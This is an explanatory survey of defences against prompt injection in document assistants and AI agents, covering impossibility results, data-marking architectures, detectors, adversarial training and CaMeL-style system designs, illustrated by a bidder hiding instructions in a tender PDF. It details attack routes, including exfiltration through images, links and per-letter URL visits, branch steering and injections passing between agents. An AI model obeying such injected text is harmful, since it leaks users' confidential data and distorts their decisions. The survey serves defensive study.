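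Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues (2026), in *The Defense Trilemma*, consider a filter that sits in front of the model and rewrites prompts before the model sees them. One would like such a filter to have three properties:

- It is continuous, which means that similar prompts come out similar.
- It leaves safe prompts unchanged.
- It is complete, which means that whatever comes out is safe.

The theorem states that no filter can have all three. The researchers checked the proof with Lean, a program that verifies mathematical arguments, so the only open question is whether its assumptions fit real filters.

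In a simple case, prompts lie on a line from 0 to 1 according to how harmful the model's response would be, and those below 0.5 count as safe. The filter must leave safe prompts unchanged, including those at 0.49, 0.499 and 0.4999. If it changed the prompt at 0.5 into a different one, it would be treating nearly identical prompts very differently and would not be continuous. So the prompt at 0.5 also passes unchanged, although it does not count as safe. The general proof applies the same reasoning to any connected space of prompts, meaning one that is all in one piece.

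Bhatt and colleagues then extend the result to nearby prompts, since one borderline prompt may not matter much. Suppose the harm score changes by at most L per unit of distance, and the filter stretches distances by a factor of at most K. After filtering, a prompt at distance d from the borderline prompt has a harm score of at least 0.5 − LKd, so the filter can make prompts close to the boundary only slightly safer. If the harm score also rises steeply enough on the unsafe side, the filter cannot offset the rise, and a region of prompts stays unsafe.

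The assumption of continuity excludes most filters in use. A detector that blocks suspicious documents changes its output abruptly, because it can pass one document intact and refuse a very similar one. Bhatt and colleagues give a counterexample of this kind, a filter that leaves everything below 0.5 unchanged and sends everything else to 0. It is complete and preserves the safe prompts. They state that their theorem does not cover training, changes to the model's design, checks on its output or filters that refuse.

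Prompts are also discrete. No text lies halfway between two texts that differ by one token, so the real set of prompts is not connected and the theorem does not apply to it directly. The paper therefore draws a continuous surface through the measured prompts. This surface must have a borderline point, but that point may not correspond to anything a person could write.

A separate theorem covers discrete prompts without this device. If a filter leaves safe prompts unchanged and makes every unsafe prompt safe, it must turn at least two different prompts into the same one. For example, a filter that deletes Bidder C's injected instruction turns the altered bid into the same text as an honest bid. The buyer wants that result, so it is hardly a defect. The paper also describes this loss of information as the way such a defence works.

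The borderline cases may also be harmless. Bhatt and colleagues point out that letting through a response at the threshold does no harm if it is only a polite refusal.

Their experiment illustrates how much the theorem depends on the filter being continuous. They measured how GPT-3.5 responded to 82 types of prompt, 66 of which produced responses above the harm threshold, and then simulated filters by moving the prompts on a map of the results. With a smooth filter, the theorem predicted that three types would remain unsafe. All three did, and 65 others were also unsafe. A filter that could make large, abrupt moves left no unsafe prompts. The prompts were users' requests for harmful content, so the experiment did not directly test instructions hidden in documents.

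### Rare failure is still possible

Neither paper shows how often a defence must fail. A theorem that rules out perfect prevention can hold whether a defence fails once in a hundred attempts or once in a trillion. Encryption is also imperfect, because an attacker might guess the key, but with a 128-bit key the chance is one in 2¹²⁸ per guess, which is negligible. Pant and colleagues themselves say that layers of imperfect protection remain worthwhile.

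Cryptographers can state how much work the best known attack on a cipher takes, and decades of attempts to find a better one support the figure. Nobody can give a comparable figure for a language model. Unlike someone guessing a key, Bidder C can learn from each failed draft, and no known argument limits what such a search will find. The lack of a known limit is a strong reason not to rely on the model alone, but nobody has proved that such a limit is impossible.

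### Models that mark data internally

Processors once had a similar weakness. They kept programs and data in the same memory, so attackers could get them to run data as a program. Modern processors can mark areas of memory as not executable. Several research groups have tried to build a comparable separation between instructions and data into language models, and the inseparability proof explicitly excludes designs that enforce one.

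*ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) changes the vectors that the model looks up at its first step. The application rotates the vector of each token that belongs to the data by 90 degrees, so the word "should" in Bidder C's PDF enters the model as a different vector from the same word in the buyer's question. Because the application applies the rotation, no text in the PDF can forge or undo it.

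After ordinary training that included no attacks, models with the rotation had separation scores 12 to 44 percentage points higher than comparable models without it. The average attack success rate fell from 14.7% to 4.9% on one static test, but only from 45% to 36% on another. To check that the rotation was responsible, the researchers removed it from the injected text alone, and the model followed that text almost twice as often.

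ASIDE seems to achieve only part of the separation that Pant and colleagues' result calls for, though they name it as an early example. It does answer their first claim, since a simple classifier could tell instructions from data perfectly at the model's first layer. It does not answer the other two, because the rotated tokens still pass through the same attention as everything else, and the model still learns what the rotation means from a finite set of examples. The model can therefore still act on a sentence even when a mark that nobody can forge shows where it came from.

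Later designs build the distinction into attention. *Heads of Security* (Shilov, Yang and colleagues, 2026) adds adjustable gates to a model's attention heads, the units that set how much weight each token gets. Suppose one head gives equal weight to the buyer's question and to Bidder C's injected instruction. A gate that multiplies the weight of untrusted text by 0.1 changes the shares to about 91% for the question and 9% for the instruction. Other heads can still read the bids normally, so the model can still compare them. Training adjusts only the gates, which amount to 18,432 numbers in GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model with about 21 billion parameters.

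Under adaptive attack, the best attacker without access to the model's internals succeeded in 97% of cases against the ordinary GPT-OSS-20B and in 10% with the gates. An attacker with full access could still succeed half the time, but needed about three times as much computation. Shilov and colleagues write that no finite evaluation can establish security. Each gate multiplies by a number greater than zero and so never closes completely, which means the gates do not provide the hard barrier that the inseparability proof exempts.

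Two other designs had similar results. *Origin Is All You Need* (2026) builds the origin of each token into attention, and reports that the success rate of two attacks with full access to the model fell from about 50% to under 2%. Each attack looked for a single string that would work across many inputs, and an attacker who tailored the string to one document might do better. *Semantic Overlays* (2026), which attaches a mark to untrusted text inside the model, tested attacks tailored to each item. Without the mark, the attack succeeded on all 50 items, nearly always at the first step of the search. With it, the attack still succeeded on 36. Further training against a simulated attacker reduced this to 7, but after another 100 training steps the attack succeeded on 9, mostly different items, as one would expect if training covers only some of the possible wordings.

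Marking data can also make a model less useful. When Shilov and colleagues adapted ASIDE to GPT-OSS-20B, the model largely lost its ability to use tools. Their own gates preserved most abilities, but on one test of tool-using assistants, Llama 3.3 70B completed 18.3% of tasks with the gates, compared with 33.7% without them.

A notebook-style tool is a fairly easy case for these designs, because the software knows which text came from the user's sources and can mark all of it as data. Separating data from instructions is harder when the user wants the assistant to follow a document, such as a PDF with guidance on filling in a form. Marking text as data also doesn't prevent errors caused by false statements. If Bidder C claims a delivery record it does not have, the claim is data, and a model that separates data from instructions perfectly will still use it in the comparison.

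A model that ignores injected instructions may also fail to mention them. Shilov and colleagues asked GPT-OSS-20B to summarise emails and flag any instructions hidden in them. It flagged 11% of the instructions without the gates and only 3% with them. Turning on only the gates that increase attention to untrusted text raised the figure to 28%, so the drop may be avoidable. With the current design, though, the buyer could get a fair ranking of the three bids without learning that Bidder C had tried to rig it.

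## The view that training and filtering can make attacks rare

The companies that build the leading models think developers can keep reducing the success rate of prompt injection, though they do not promise to end it. They treat it like spam or fraud, which email providers and banks have never eliminated but limit enough that people still use email and bank cards.

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), a December post about an AI agent that operates a web browser, compares prompt injection to online scams and calls it "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". The company aims instead to keep making attacks harder. A month earlier, its *Understanding prompt injections* (2025) set the goal of making AI systems as safe to work with as a trustworthy colleague who knows about security. That goal allows for some successful attacks, since even such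 a colleague occasionally falls for a scam.

Anthropic and Google have similar aims. In *Mitigating the risk of prompt injections in browser use*, Anthropic hopes for agents that handle valuable tasks "without significant prompt injection risk", but describes the problem as far from solved and a 1% attack success rate as a meaningful risk. Google DeepMind (2025) wants to make attacks "much harder, costlier, and more complex", since no model is completely immune. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, writes that indirect prompt injection is not a problem you "solve" and move on from. Anthropic has since reported a browser test in which no attack on its Claude Opus 5 succeeded, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*.

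Raising the cost of a successful attack works best against attackers who make a little money from each of many victims. An attack is profitable if its chance of success multiplied by the gain exceeds its cost. A scammer who spends €1 per attempt and takes €100 from each victim needs a success rate above 1%, so a defence that reduces the rate to 0.1% makes the scam lose money. Bidder C might make €200,000 from the contract. A 2% chance of that is worth €4,000, far more than it costs to add a paragraph to a PDF. The risk that the buyer finds the paragraph and excludes C from the tender may deter C more than any filter.

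Fraud is also easier to notice afterwards than a distorted ranking, because an unfamiliar payment shows up on a bank statement.

### Marking the untrusted text

The simplest defence is to tell the model which text it should not obey. The software puts a marker before and after each of the three bids, and the system prompt identifies everything between the markers as data. Spotlighting, a technique from 2024, can also change the text itself, for example by replacing every space with a rare character, so that each phrase is marked as coming from a bid. Sandwiching repeats the buyer's question after the bids, so that the model reads it last.

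Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (2025) describes a related method in Gemini, where the software surrounds outside content with reminders to do the user's task and ignore hostile instructions.

These methods require no training, but they assume that the model will follow the marks and reminders. The models that Ye and colleagues studied often relied on a text's style rather than its role label, even when the label was genuine.

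Phan, Pham and Nguyen (2026), in *MINE*, tested several of these defences on questions about short encyclopedia passages, each containing an injected instruction to do something unrelated. Against Llama 3.1 70B, the attacks succeeded 70.5% of the time without a defence, 56.6% with spotlighting and 29.4% with sandwiching. One type of attack, which leads up to its instruction through a natural change of topic, still succeeded 96.8% of the time against spotlighting.

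Reminders also worked less well in longer texts. Attacks got past a simple reminder 43.1% of the time in short passages and 81.4% of the time in texts of about 4,000 words, which is shorter than many bids.

### Detectors, and why documents are hard to filter

When a detector flags a passage or file, the software can remove the text, block the answer or warn the user. Google has built such detectors for Gemini, using attacks that security researchers had reported. The user then sees a warning, refusal or partial answer, as described in Google's guidance for Workspace. Google's account of these detectors covers Gemini in Workspace and the Gemini app but does not mention NotebookLM.

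With such a detector, the buyer might receive a comparison of A and B and a warning about C's file. This is a good result if C has cheated, but if the detector has wrongly flagged an honest bid, it has removed C from the competition, and the buyer has to notice the warning and put C back.

Developers can update a detector much faster than they can retrain a large model, which is one reason OpenAI gives for running monitors alongside its training. Anthropic scans all untrusted content in Claude's input and adjusts Claude's behaviour when it finds an apparent attack.

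Attacks are harder to detect in a document assistant than in a chatbot. A chatbot filter can check what the user types, and users have few honest reasons to tell a chatbot to disregard its rules. But documents are full of legitimate instructions. Manuals consist largely of commands, contracts set out what each party must do, and emails contain requests. An honest bid might ask the evaluators to disregard an earlier price list and use the one in the annex, a request that looks a lot like an injected instruction.

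Rai (2026), in *Context-Aware Prompt Injection Detection via Small Language Models in RAG Pipelines*, gives the example of a command to delete all previous output, which belongs in the manual for a disk utility but is hostile in a news item that an assistant has retrieved. Rai tested several detectors on such material. Prompt-Guard-86M, a public detector from Meta, caught 90.0% of the attacks but flagged 69.0% of the harmless texts.

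Rai's detector checks whether the retrieved text fits the user's question. It caught 99.4% of attacks and wrongly flagged 2.6% of harmless texts. Rai also made 120 pairs of texts in which the same sentence was harmless in one and hostile in the other. The detector classified both texts correctly in 75% of the pairs, compared with 54% for a widely used public classifier and 17.5% for a keyword filter. These results are probably optimistic, because Rai used a language model to generate both the training and the test examples. Rai does not claim that the detector would withstand an attacker who adapts to it.

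Even a false alarm rate of 2.6% is a problem if attacks are rare. Suppose one passage in a thousand contains an attack. Among 100,000 passages, a detector as good as Rai's would flag 99 of the 100 hostile ones and about 2,600 harmless ones, so 96% of its warnings would be false. A developer can reduce false alarms by making the detector less sensitive, but then it misses more attacks.

Bidder C could also avoid giving instructions and just state that an independent panel has already rated its bid the best. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble the tricks people use on each other, and that filters usually miss the well-developed ones. Spotting such an attack becomes as hard as spotting a lie, often without the information needed to check it. In Rai's results, the detection rate fell almost to zero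 on a benchmark of fluent false statements, which the detector was not designed to catch.

A detector can also stop every attack and still leave the user with few useful answers. Phan and colleagues tested a trained detector that removes suspected instructions. It cut the attack success rate against Llama 3.1 70B on short passages to zero. But when the attacks changed the topic naturally, the model answered only 4.0% of the questions correctly, apparently because the detector had removed the evidence along with the attack.

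### Training the model to rank its sources

Training can teach the model to ignore injected instructions. In 2024, OpenAI researchers introduced the instruction hierarchy, which ranks instructions by where they come from. The developer's system prompt ranks highest, followed by the user's messages and then by outside material such as documents. The model is trained on examples in which these levels conflict, each paired with a response that follows the ranking. In the buyer's case, the model would learn to rank the bids by the buyer's criteria even though one of the bids contains an instruction to rank them differently.

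StruQ, from the same period, uses a stricter format. The software puts the user's instruction and the documents in separate sections marked with reserved tokens. It removes any such tokens from the documents so that an attacker cannot forge a boundary. The developers train the model on examples in which the document section contains an instruction and the correct response ignores it. The separation resembles that of a parameterised database query, except that a database enforces it and the model is only trained to follow it.

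SecAlign, StruQ's successor, trains the model on two possible responses to each poisoned input, one that answers the user and one that obeys the attacker. Training makes the first response more likely relative to the second, so the model learns from the incorrect response as well as the correct one.

*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares Meta SecAlign, a later version of SecAlign, with marking and with detectors. The comparison uses AgentDojo, a collection of simulated tasks in which an assistant uses tools such as email and banking. The table gives the results for Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on a static test with 420 attacked cases and 97 clean ones.

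| Defence | Attack success rate | User's task completed, under attack | User's task completed, no attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 33.3% | 44.5% | 61.9% |
| Spotlighting | 29.1% | 43.3% | 57.7% |
| Sandwiching | 17.1% | 49.1% | 60.8% |
| PromptGuard (detector) | 10.3% | 25.5% | 63.9% |
| PIGuard (detector) | 3.3% | 33.8% | 63.9% |
| Meta SecAlign (training) | 3.5% | 58.5% | 64.9% |

PIGuard and Meta SecAlign stopped about the same share of attacks, but the assistant finished far more of its work under attack with Meta SecAlign. With PIGuard, the assistant was less useful than with no defence, probably because PIGuard removed information that the task required. Training therefore looks like the best of the older methods on this test.

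This view depends on future attacks resembling those in the training data. StruQ and SecAlign were trained on a fixed mixture of hand-written attack templates, and attackers who adapt can get past defences that do well on static tests.

### Training against an automated attacker

The large companies now generate attacks automatically. OpenAI trained a language model to attack its browser agent by writing injected instructions. This attacker proposes a text, a simulator shows how the agent would react, and the attacker revises the text and tries again. The attacker can also read the agent's reasoning, which OpenAI does not show to outsiders, so it should find weaknesses sooner than they do. In one case, it planted an email that made the agent send the user's resignation to the chief executive instead of writing the out-of-office reply the user had asked for. OpenAI then trained the agent to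 resist the attacks that had worked.

Gavish describes a similar cycle at Google. Staff, automated systems and outside researchers find new attacks, and software generates variants of them. Google uses the variants to retrain its detectors and to make Gemini more resistant. It tests whether a change helps by running simulated attacks on products such as Gmail and Docs with and without the change.

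OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes a larger version of the method. GPT‑Red is a model that OpenAI trained to attack other models while they learned to resist it. OpenAI rewarded GPT‑Red for each successful attack, and rewarded the defending models for resisting the attack and completing their original task. It then used GPT‑Red's attacks to train GPT‑5.6, and reports that this made the model much harder to attack without reducing its normal abilities or making it refuse legitimate requests.

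*GPT-Red* (2026) acknowledges that the attacker has had less training on attacks that take several turns or use images and other media. The second gap matters for document assistants that receive pages as images. OpenAI announced GPT‑Red on 15 July 2026, the same day Måløy reproduced the attack on Copilot in Word with GPT‑5.6. This shows that attacks on the trained model could still work in a widely used product, although one success after an unknown number of attempts does not show that the training failed.

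*CoER* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) also trained an attacker and a defender against each other, and measured what each stage of the training contributed. The attacker can plant several injected instructions during one task, revising later ones based on how the assistant responded to earlier ones. Automatic checks decide whether the attack succeeded and whether the assistant finished its task. The defender scores 1 for finishing safely, −0.2 for staying safe without finishing (for example, by refusing to act), and −1 if the attack succeeds. Each side also trains against older versions of the other, so that the defender keeps its resistance to earlier attacks.

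Attacks on the defender, Qwen3.5-9B, succeeded in 41.3% of 1,187 cases before training and 25.8% after the joint training. The rate fell to 0.2% only after a further stage. In that stage, the researchers ran their trained attackers against two stronger models, collected 5,760 runs that ended safely with the task complete, and trained Qwen3.5-9B to imitate these runs. In a separate comparison, imitation without the joint training left a rate of 6.0%, so both stages helped. The final model also completed 80.5% of tasks when nobody attacked it, up from 77.9%.

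The protection was weaker against more persistent or less familiar attackers. When four attackers had two attempts each, at least one attempt succeeded in 5.0% of cases. On AgentLAB, another group's benchmark, attacks by GPT‑5.4 succeeded 14.1% of the time, compared with 37.4% for the untrained model. CoER assumes that the attackers used in training are representative of those the assistant will meet later. Zhang and colleagues note that their attacker shares the defender's base model, and that a different kind of attacker might find weaknesses it misses.

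### Checking actions against the user's request

An automated attacker may find one trick that works and keep repeating it. When He et al. added attacks from an existing automated attacker to a model's training data, the success rate of one unfamiliar family of attacks rose from 25.7% to 30.7%. Most of the added attacks followed one of two templates, so the model had learned to recognise little beyond those templates.

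Their own method, RETA, also rewards the attacker for novelty. A language model summarises the strategy behind each attack and scores, from 1 to 5, how well a growing dictionary of earlier strategies explains it. The novelty reward is

1 − (score − 1)/4

so an attack that the dictionary fully explains earns nothing, and one that it does not explain at all earns 1.

RETA also trains the defended model to reason in writing, before each action, about whether the latest material tries to divert it from the user's task and whether its planned action follows from that task alone. Suppose Bidder C's file contains an order to email the other two suppliers. C can word the order in many ways but cannot change the buyer's request to compare three bids, which does not require sending any emails. Training rewards the model for resisting the attack, completing the user's task and, with less weight, reasoning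 soundly about both questions.

In tests by He and colleagues, six kinds of adaptive attack succeeded on average 2.92% of the time with RETA on Qwen3-4B, compared with 32.1% without a defence. On Llama 3.1 8B, the rate fell from 14.2% to 3.75%. The researchers ran each attack on only 40 cases per model, so the averages with RETA correspond to seven and nine successes in 240 runs. They had picked cases in which the undefended model was already vulnerable, which makes the results more impressive, but the sample is still small.

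RETA makes the models somewhat less useful. Without any attack, Qwen3-4B completed 60.8% of its tasks, down from 61.9%, and Llama 3.1 8B completed 45.4%, down from 48.5%. The written reasoning also makes the assistant slower. Some tasks failed because the model rejected harmless information merely for coming from outside. This would be especially damaging in a document assistant, which gets nearly all its useful information from outside. In some successful attacks, the model correctly described the instruction as untrusted but still carried it out.

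The method assumes that the user's request shows which actions are legitimate. This works well against an unwanted email or bank transfer. It helps less when Bidder C's instruction concerns the ranking itself, because the buyer asked for a ranking and the assistant can bias it without taking any unusual action. He and colleagues tested assistants that use tools, not ones that only answer questions about documents.

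### Keeping only the relevant text

Phan and colleagues propose MINE, a method that keeps the parts of the retrieved text most relevant to the user's question and discards the rest. They hope this will remove injected instructions without having to detect them.

The software first splits the text into pieces of a sentence or more and turns each piece and the question into vectors. It then looks for a group of pieces with a high value of

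−½ log(1 − s²) − 0.4V

where s is the cosine similarity between the question and the average of the chosen pieces, and V is the average squared distance of those pieces from their average. The first term rewards relevance. With natural logarithms, it is 0.14 at a similarity of 0.5 and 0.83 at a similarity of 0.9. The second term penalises pieces that do not fit with the others. Checking every possible group would take far too long, so the software gives each piece a weight, adjusts all the weights together in 20 steps and keeps the pieces with the highest weights. It keeps five pieces from a short text and 40 from a long one, and tells the model to answer from these alone.

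If the buyer asks about delivery times, an instruction in C's file to send out the budget ceiling should score poorly and be excluded. In the test on short passages with Llama 3.1 70B, MINE reduced the average attack success rate from 70.5% to 0.55%. Selecting by similarity alone let 7.6% of attacks through, so the second term clearly helps. On passages without attacks, MINE lowered the share of questions the model answered correctly only slightly, from 92.5% to 92.2%.

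The results were worse when the attacker knew the method and wrote text that matched the topic of the document. Phan and colleagues placed two such insertions at opposite ends of each passage. These attacks succeeded 4.8% of the time in short passages and 23.2% of the time in long ones, where the share of correct answers also fell to 65.1%. MINE still gave more correct answers than any other defence in the comparison.

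Phan and colleagues designed MINE to filter out injected instructions, which they assume are off-topic, and not poisoned text, which stays on topic in order to change the answer. Bidder C's attack is an instruction, but it is about which bid offers the best value, which is what the buyer asked. The filter could therefore rate it as highly relevant and place it near the top of the evidence. The filter might also discard a clause that appears in only one bid, such as C's right to raise its fees after a year, because the clause does not resemble the other pieces. Phan and colleagues add that their way of splitting text works poorly on tables, and bids usually set out their prices in tables.

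## The view that protection must sit outside the model

Training and filtering both try to stop the model from obeying Bidder C. Other specialists assume that the model will sometimes obey, and want to design the software around it so that obeying does little harm. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2026) proposes treating the model as an untrusted component, much as an operating system treats the programs it runs. The operating system checks each request to open a file or use the network against rules that the program cannot change, without judging whether the program is honest. Rehberger, who found the NotebookLM leak, is a co-author of the paper.

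A defence outside the model is ordinary software that limits what the model's output can do, whatever an attacker has made the model write. For example, blocking all external images reliably prevents attacks that depend on them.

### The lethal trifecta

An attacker can steal data from an assistant that has access to private data, reads untrusted content and can send data out. Willison (2025) named this combination in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*. If the assistant lacks any one of the three, the attacker has no private data to steal, no way to give the assistant instructions, or no way to receive the data.

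The buyer's notebook contains both private data and untrusted content by design. The buyer could leave out the note with the budget ceiling, but A's and B's prices are also confidential, and they come in untrusted files. Removing the untrusted content would mean not reading the bids. That leaves the route for sending data out, which Willison considers generally the easiest of the three to remove. Most vendors have fixed leaks like the one in NotebookLM by closing that route.

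The trifecta is a test for theft. A distorted answer requires only untrusted content and someone who reads the result.

### Blocking images and links

The simplest rule is to show no outside images and no clickable links. Links make many answers more useful, so Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, suggested allowing only addresses on an approved list of sites that an attacker cannot use to collect data.

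Such lists are hard to get right. Willison's collection *45 posts tagged “exfiltration-attacks”* includes two failures. The email assistant Superhuman accepted images from a Google domain that also hosts online forms, and a form can store whatever data a request carries. Salesforce's list still contained a domain whose registration had lapsed, and the researchers who noticed this registered it. Both companies have fixed these gaps. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) points out that an approved site may also redirect visitors to another site.

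OpenAI therefore checks the exact address instead of the site. ChatGPT loads an address automatically only if a separate crawler, which has no access to users' conversations, has already found that address on the public web. The crawler would not have found an address containing the buyer's budget ceiling. According to OpenAI's *Designing agents to resist prompt injection*, the company's software in such cases either tells the model to find another way or shows the user what it would send and asks for confirmation. In Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, Rehberger judges that the problem is not solved but that attacks have become more complex.

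Data can leak even if a tool may open only existing addresses, because the choice among them carries information. Anthropic's Claude had a tool that could open addresses the user had typed, addresses from a search, and links on pages it had already opened. As Willison reported in July 2026, Ayush Paul built a site with a separate link for each letter and gave Claude a reason to spell out the user's name by following them. The sequence of visits revealed the name, although no single address contained it. With ten links per page, one for each digit, six visits would reveal a six-digit budget ceiling. Anthropic has since stopped the tool from following links on pages it has fetched.

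Users who want a stricter rule can turn on OpenAI's Lockdown Mode. The company introduced it for organisations in February 2026 and began extending it to personal accounts in June, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026). It limits browsing to stored copies of pages, restricts images in answers, and turns off the research and agent features. Users can still upload files, so the buyer could compare the bids in this mode. OpenAI's help page, *Lockdown Mode*, warns that connected apps may still leak data and that an instruction hidden in an uploaded file could still "cause an incorrect answer".

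### One model that plans and one that reads

Blocking every route by which data could leave is not practical for an assistant that has to send emails. In 2023, Willison proposed dividing such an assistant's work between two language models. The privileged model handles the user's request and can use tools, but never receives untrusted text. The quarantined model reads the untrusted text but has no tools. A controller, which is ordinary software, passes material between them.

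Suppose the buyer asks the assistant to compare the bids and email the comparison to a manager. The privileged model instructs the controller to have the quarantined model compare the bids, and to store the result under a name such as VAR1. The quarantined model reads the bids and writes the comparison. The privileged model, which never receives the contents of VAR1, then instructs the controller to email them to the manager. If C's file contains an order to email the other bidders, it reaches only the quarantined model, which cannot send email.

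The privileged model can safely see the quarantined model's output if the controller can verify it, for example by checking that it is one of a fixed set of categories. Free text could contain the injected instruction, so the privileged model sees only a variable name in its place. Willison called this solution "pretty bad", since it makes software harder to build and less pleasant to use, and one mistake that lets untrusted text reach the privileged model undoes the protection.

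The design also had a gap, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind identified in 2025. Suppose the buyer asks the assistant to find the finance director's address in the project correspondence and send the comparison there. That correspondence includes Bidder C's emails, and an injected instruction in one of them can make the quarantined model return C's own address. The privileged model receives only a variable name and sends the comparison, with A's and B's prices, to C. The attacker has changed the data that a legitimate action uses, without adding an action.

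### How CaMeL tracks each value

Debenedetti and colleagues built CaMeL to close this gap. *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) describes how it works. The privileged model turns the user's request into a program in a restricted form of Python before the system reads the untrusted text. A special interpreter runs the program and tags each value with its source and who may read it. Values calculated from other values inherit their tags. Before each action, the interpreter checks the tags against a set of rules.

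For the request to compare the bids and email the result to the manager, a simplified program might look like this:

```
bids = [read("A.pdf"), read("B.pdf"), read("C.pdf")]
notes = [quarantined("Summarise price and terms", b) for b in bids]
report = quarantined("Which bid is the best value?", notes)
send_email(to=contact("manager"), body=report)
```

The first line loads the bids, and the interpreter tags them as outside material that only the buyer's staff may read. In the second line, the quarantined model reads each bid separately. Bidder C's file contains an instruction to email the budget ceiling to C. The model has no tools, so it can at most write something odd, which the interpreter stores as C's notes. The budget ceiling is also safe because no line of the program loads it.

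The third line produces the comparison, which inherits the tags of all three bids. Before the last line sends it, the interpreter checks the recipient and the tags. The manager's address comes from the buyer's own contacts, and the manager may read the bids, so the interpreter allows the email. If the address had come from C's correspondence, its tag would have shown this, and the interpreter would have refused or asked the buyer.

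Bidder C cannot add a fifth line to the program, however it words its PDF, because the model that writes the program never receives untrusted text. This protection therefore does not depend on anyone recognising an attack. It resembles a parameterised database query, in which the command is fixed before the data arrives.

### The guarantee does not cover the answer

The same attack can still succeed another way. C's instruction could make the quarantined model write in its notes that C never raises its fees, although the contract allows increases after a year. It could also plant a further instruction in those notes for whichever model compares the bids. The third line passes the notes on all three bids to the quarantined model, which may follow the planted instruction and report that A has a poor delivery record. The email then goes to the right person, naming C as the best value.

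CaMeL has worked as intended. Its guarantee covers which actions the assistant can take and where data can go, but not whether the text that reaches the user is true. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), which builds on CaMeL, an injected instruction that reaches the quarantined model can "only alter the value bound to a variable". This severely restricts an attacker when the assistant books flights or sends payments, but in a notebook-style tool that value is usually the answer itself.

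Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) note in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* that CaMeL's designers explicitly say preventing this kind of harm is not one of their goals. Narisetty and colleagues expect the gap to matter more as people act on more text written by AI agents.

### What CaMeL costs

CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks under attack, compared with 84% for an undefended assistant, and no attack within its threat model succeeded. Narisetty and colleagues report these figures, which come from CaMeL's designers and are for OpenAI's o3. CaMeL also used about 2.8 times as many input tokens and 2.7 times as many output tokens.

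*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) later found a larger drop in completed tasks with newer models. It tested systems in which one agent delegates work to several others and every agent runs CaMeL. On 112 industrial maintenance tasks, CaMeL lowered the share completed by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models. The average loss was 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Models that plan better seem to lose fewer tasks to CaMeL's restrictions, so the loss may keep shrinking as models improve.

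On a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, with 949 attacked cases per model, CaMeL reduced the average attack success rate from 12.9% to 0.2%. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack even without CaMeL. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that this result does not show general robustness, because the attacks were fixed in advance, and stronger attacks that adapt to the model might work.

Most of the tasks failed because the model had to write the whole program before seeing any data. If Bidder B put its prices in a separate annex, an ordinary assistant would follow the reference and open it, but a program with no step for opening an annex would continue without the prices. In several maintenance tasks, an agent could not find data for the exact machine or period requested and returned data for a similar one, which the program used without detecting the mismatch. A buyer could get Bidder A's prices for the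 wrong year in the same way, even with no attacker involved.

CaMeL does worst on open-ended work. *AgentDyn* (2026) tests assistants on tasks where new steps come up along the way, such as requesting a one-time password by email. CaMeL completed none of these tasks, according to *DRIFT* (2025), which presents a rival defence. Comparing three bids is far more predictable, so CaMeL would probably reduce task completion much less there.

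### Ways around the separation

Running CaMeL on each agent does not necessarily protect a group of agents. Peters-Gill and colleagues demonstrated this with three agents, each running CaMeL. One looked up job applicants in a database, one sent messages, and one coordinated the other two. An injected instruction in the database passed through the first agent and the coordinator as data, without affecting either. But the coordinator included the summary of the applicants, which contained the instruction, in its request to the messaging agent. The messaging agent treats such requests as coming from its user, so it obeyed the instruction by also emailing the applicants' details to an outside address.

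This repeats the mistake behind SQL injection, and the researchers propose a similar remedy. Their extended version passes the request and the data to the next agent through separate channels, and the interpreter rejects any request that depends on a tool's output. None of the attacks in their test succeeded against this version, but the share of maintenance tasks completed fell by another 3.2 points on average.

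Untrusted data can also influence which of the planned steps the program takes. If the program sends a rejection to any bidder whose price exceeds the ceiling, C can avoid it with an instruction that makes the quarantined model report a lower price. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) call this branch steering in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, and found it when they adapted the two-model design to agents that operate a computer. Extra defences reduced the problem but did not remove it. *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026) goes further and restricts the choices a program may make based on untrusted data, but still lists effects that depend on meaning as an open challenge.

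Data can also leak through a program's behaviour. If a program opens a public web page only when the budget exceeds €1 million, whoever runs the page learns something about the budget from whether a visitor arrives. CaMeL's designers demonstrated two leaks of this general type against their own system, so its protection against data theft is strong but incomplete.

### Designs for particular tasks

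Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, think a general-purpose agent built on current models is unlikely to offer reliable guarantees. They recommend building agents for particular tasks, on the principle that once a model has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any consequential action. They describe six designs that apply this principle to different degrees.

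| Design | How it works | What injected text can still do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results | Nothing, if it is in a document |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of actions before reading | Change the content of a planned action, such as the body of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted result, which the software then combines | Falsify the result for its own document |
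| Dual model | One model plans and another reads, as in Willison's proposal | Falsify what the reading model returns |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a program first, as in CaMeL | Falsify the values that the program uses |
| Context minimisation | The software removes text, such as the user's request, once the model no longer needs it | Influence any step before the removal |

Map-reduce is the most interesting of these for the buyer, because it protects part of the answer. One of the paper's case studies is an assistant that ranks job applicants. A separate model reads each CV and fills in a form with fixed fields, such as years of experience, and ordinary software ranks the applicants from the forms. An applicant can still exaggerate their own record but cannot discredit other applicants, because no model reads two CVs together.

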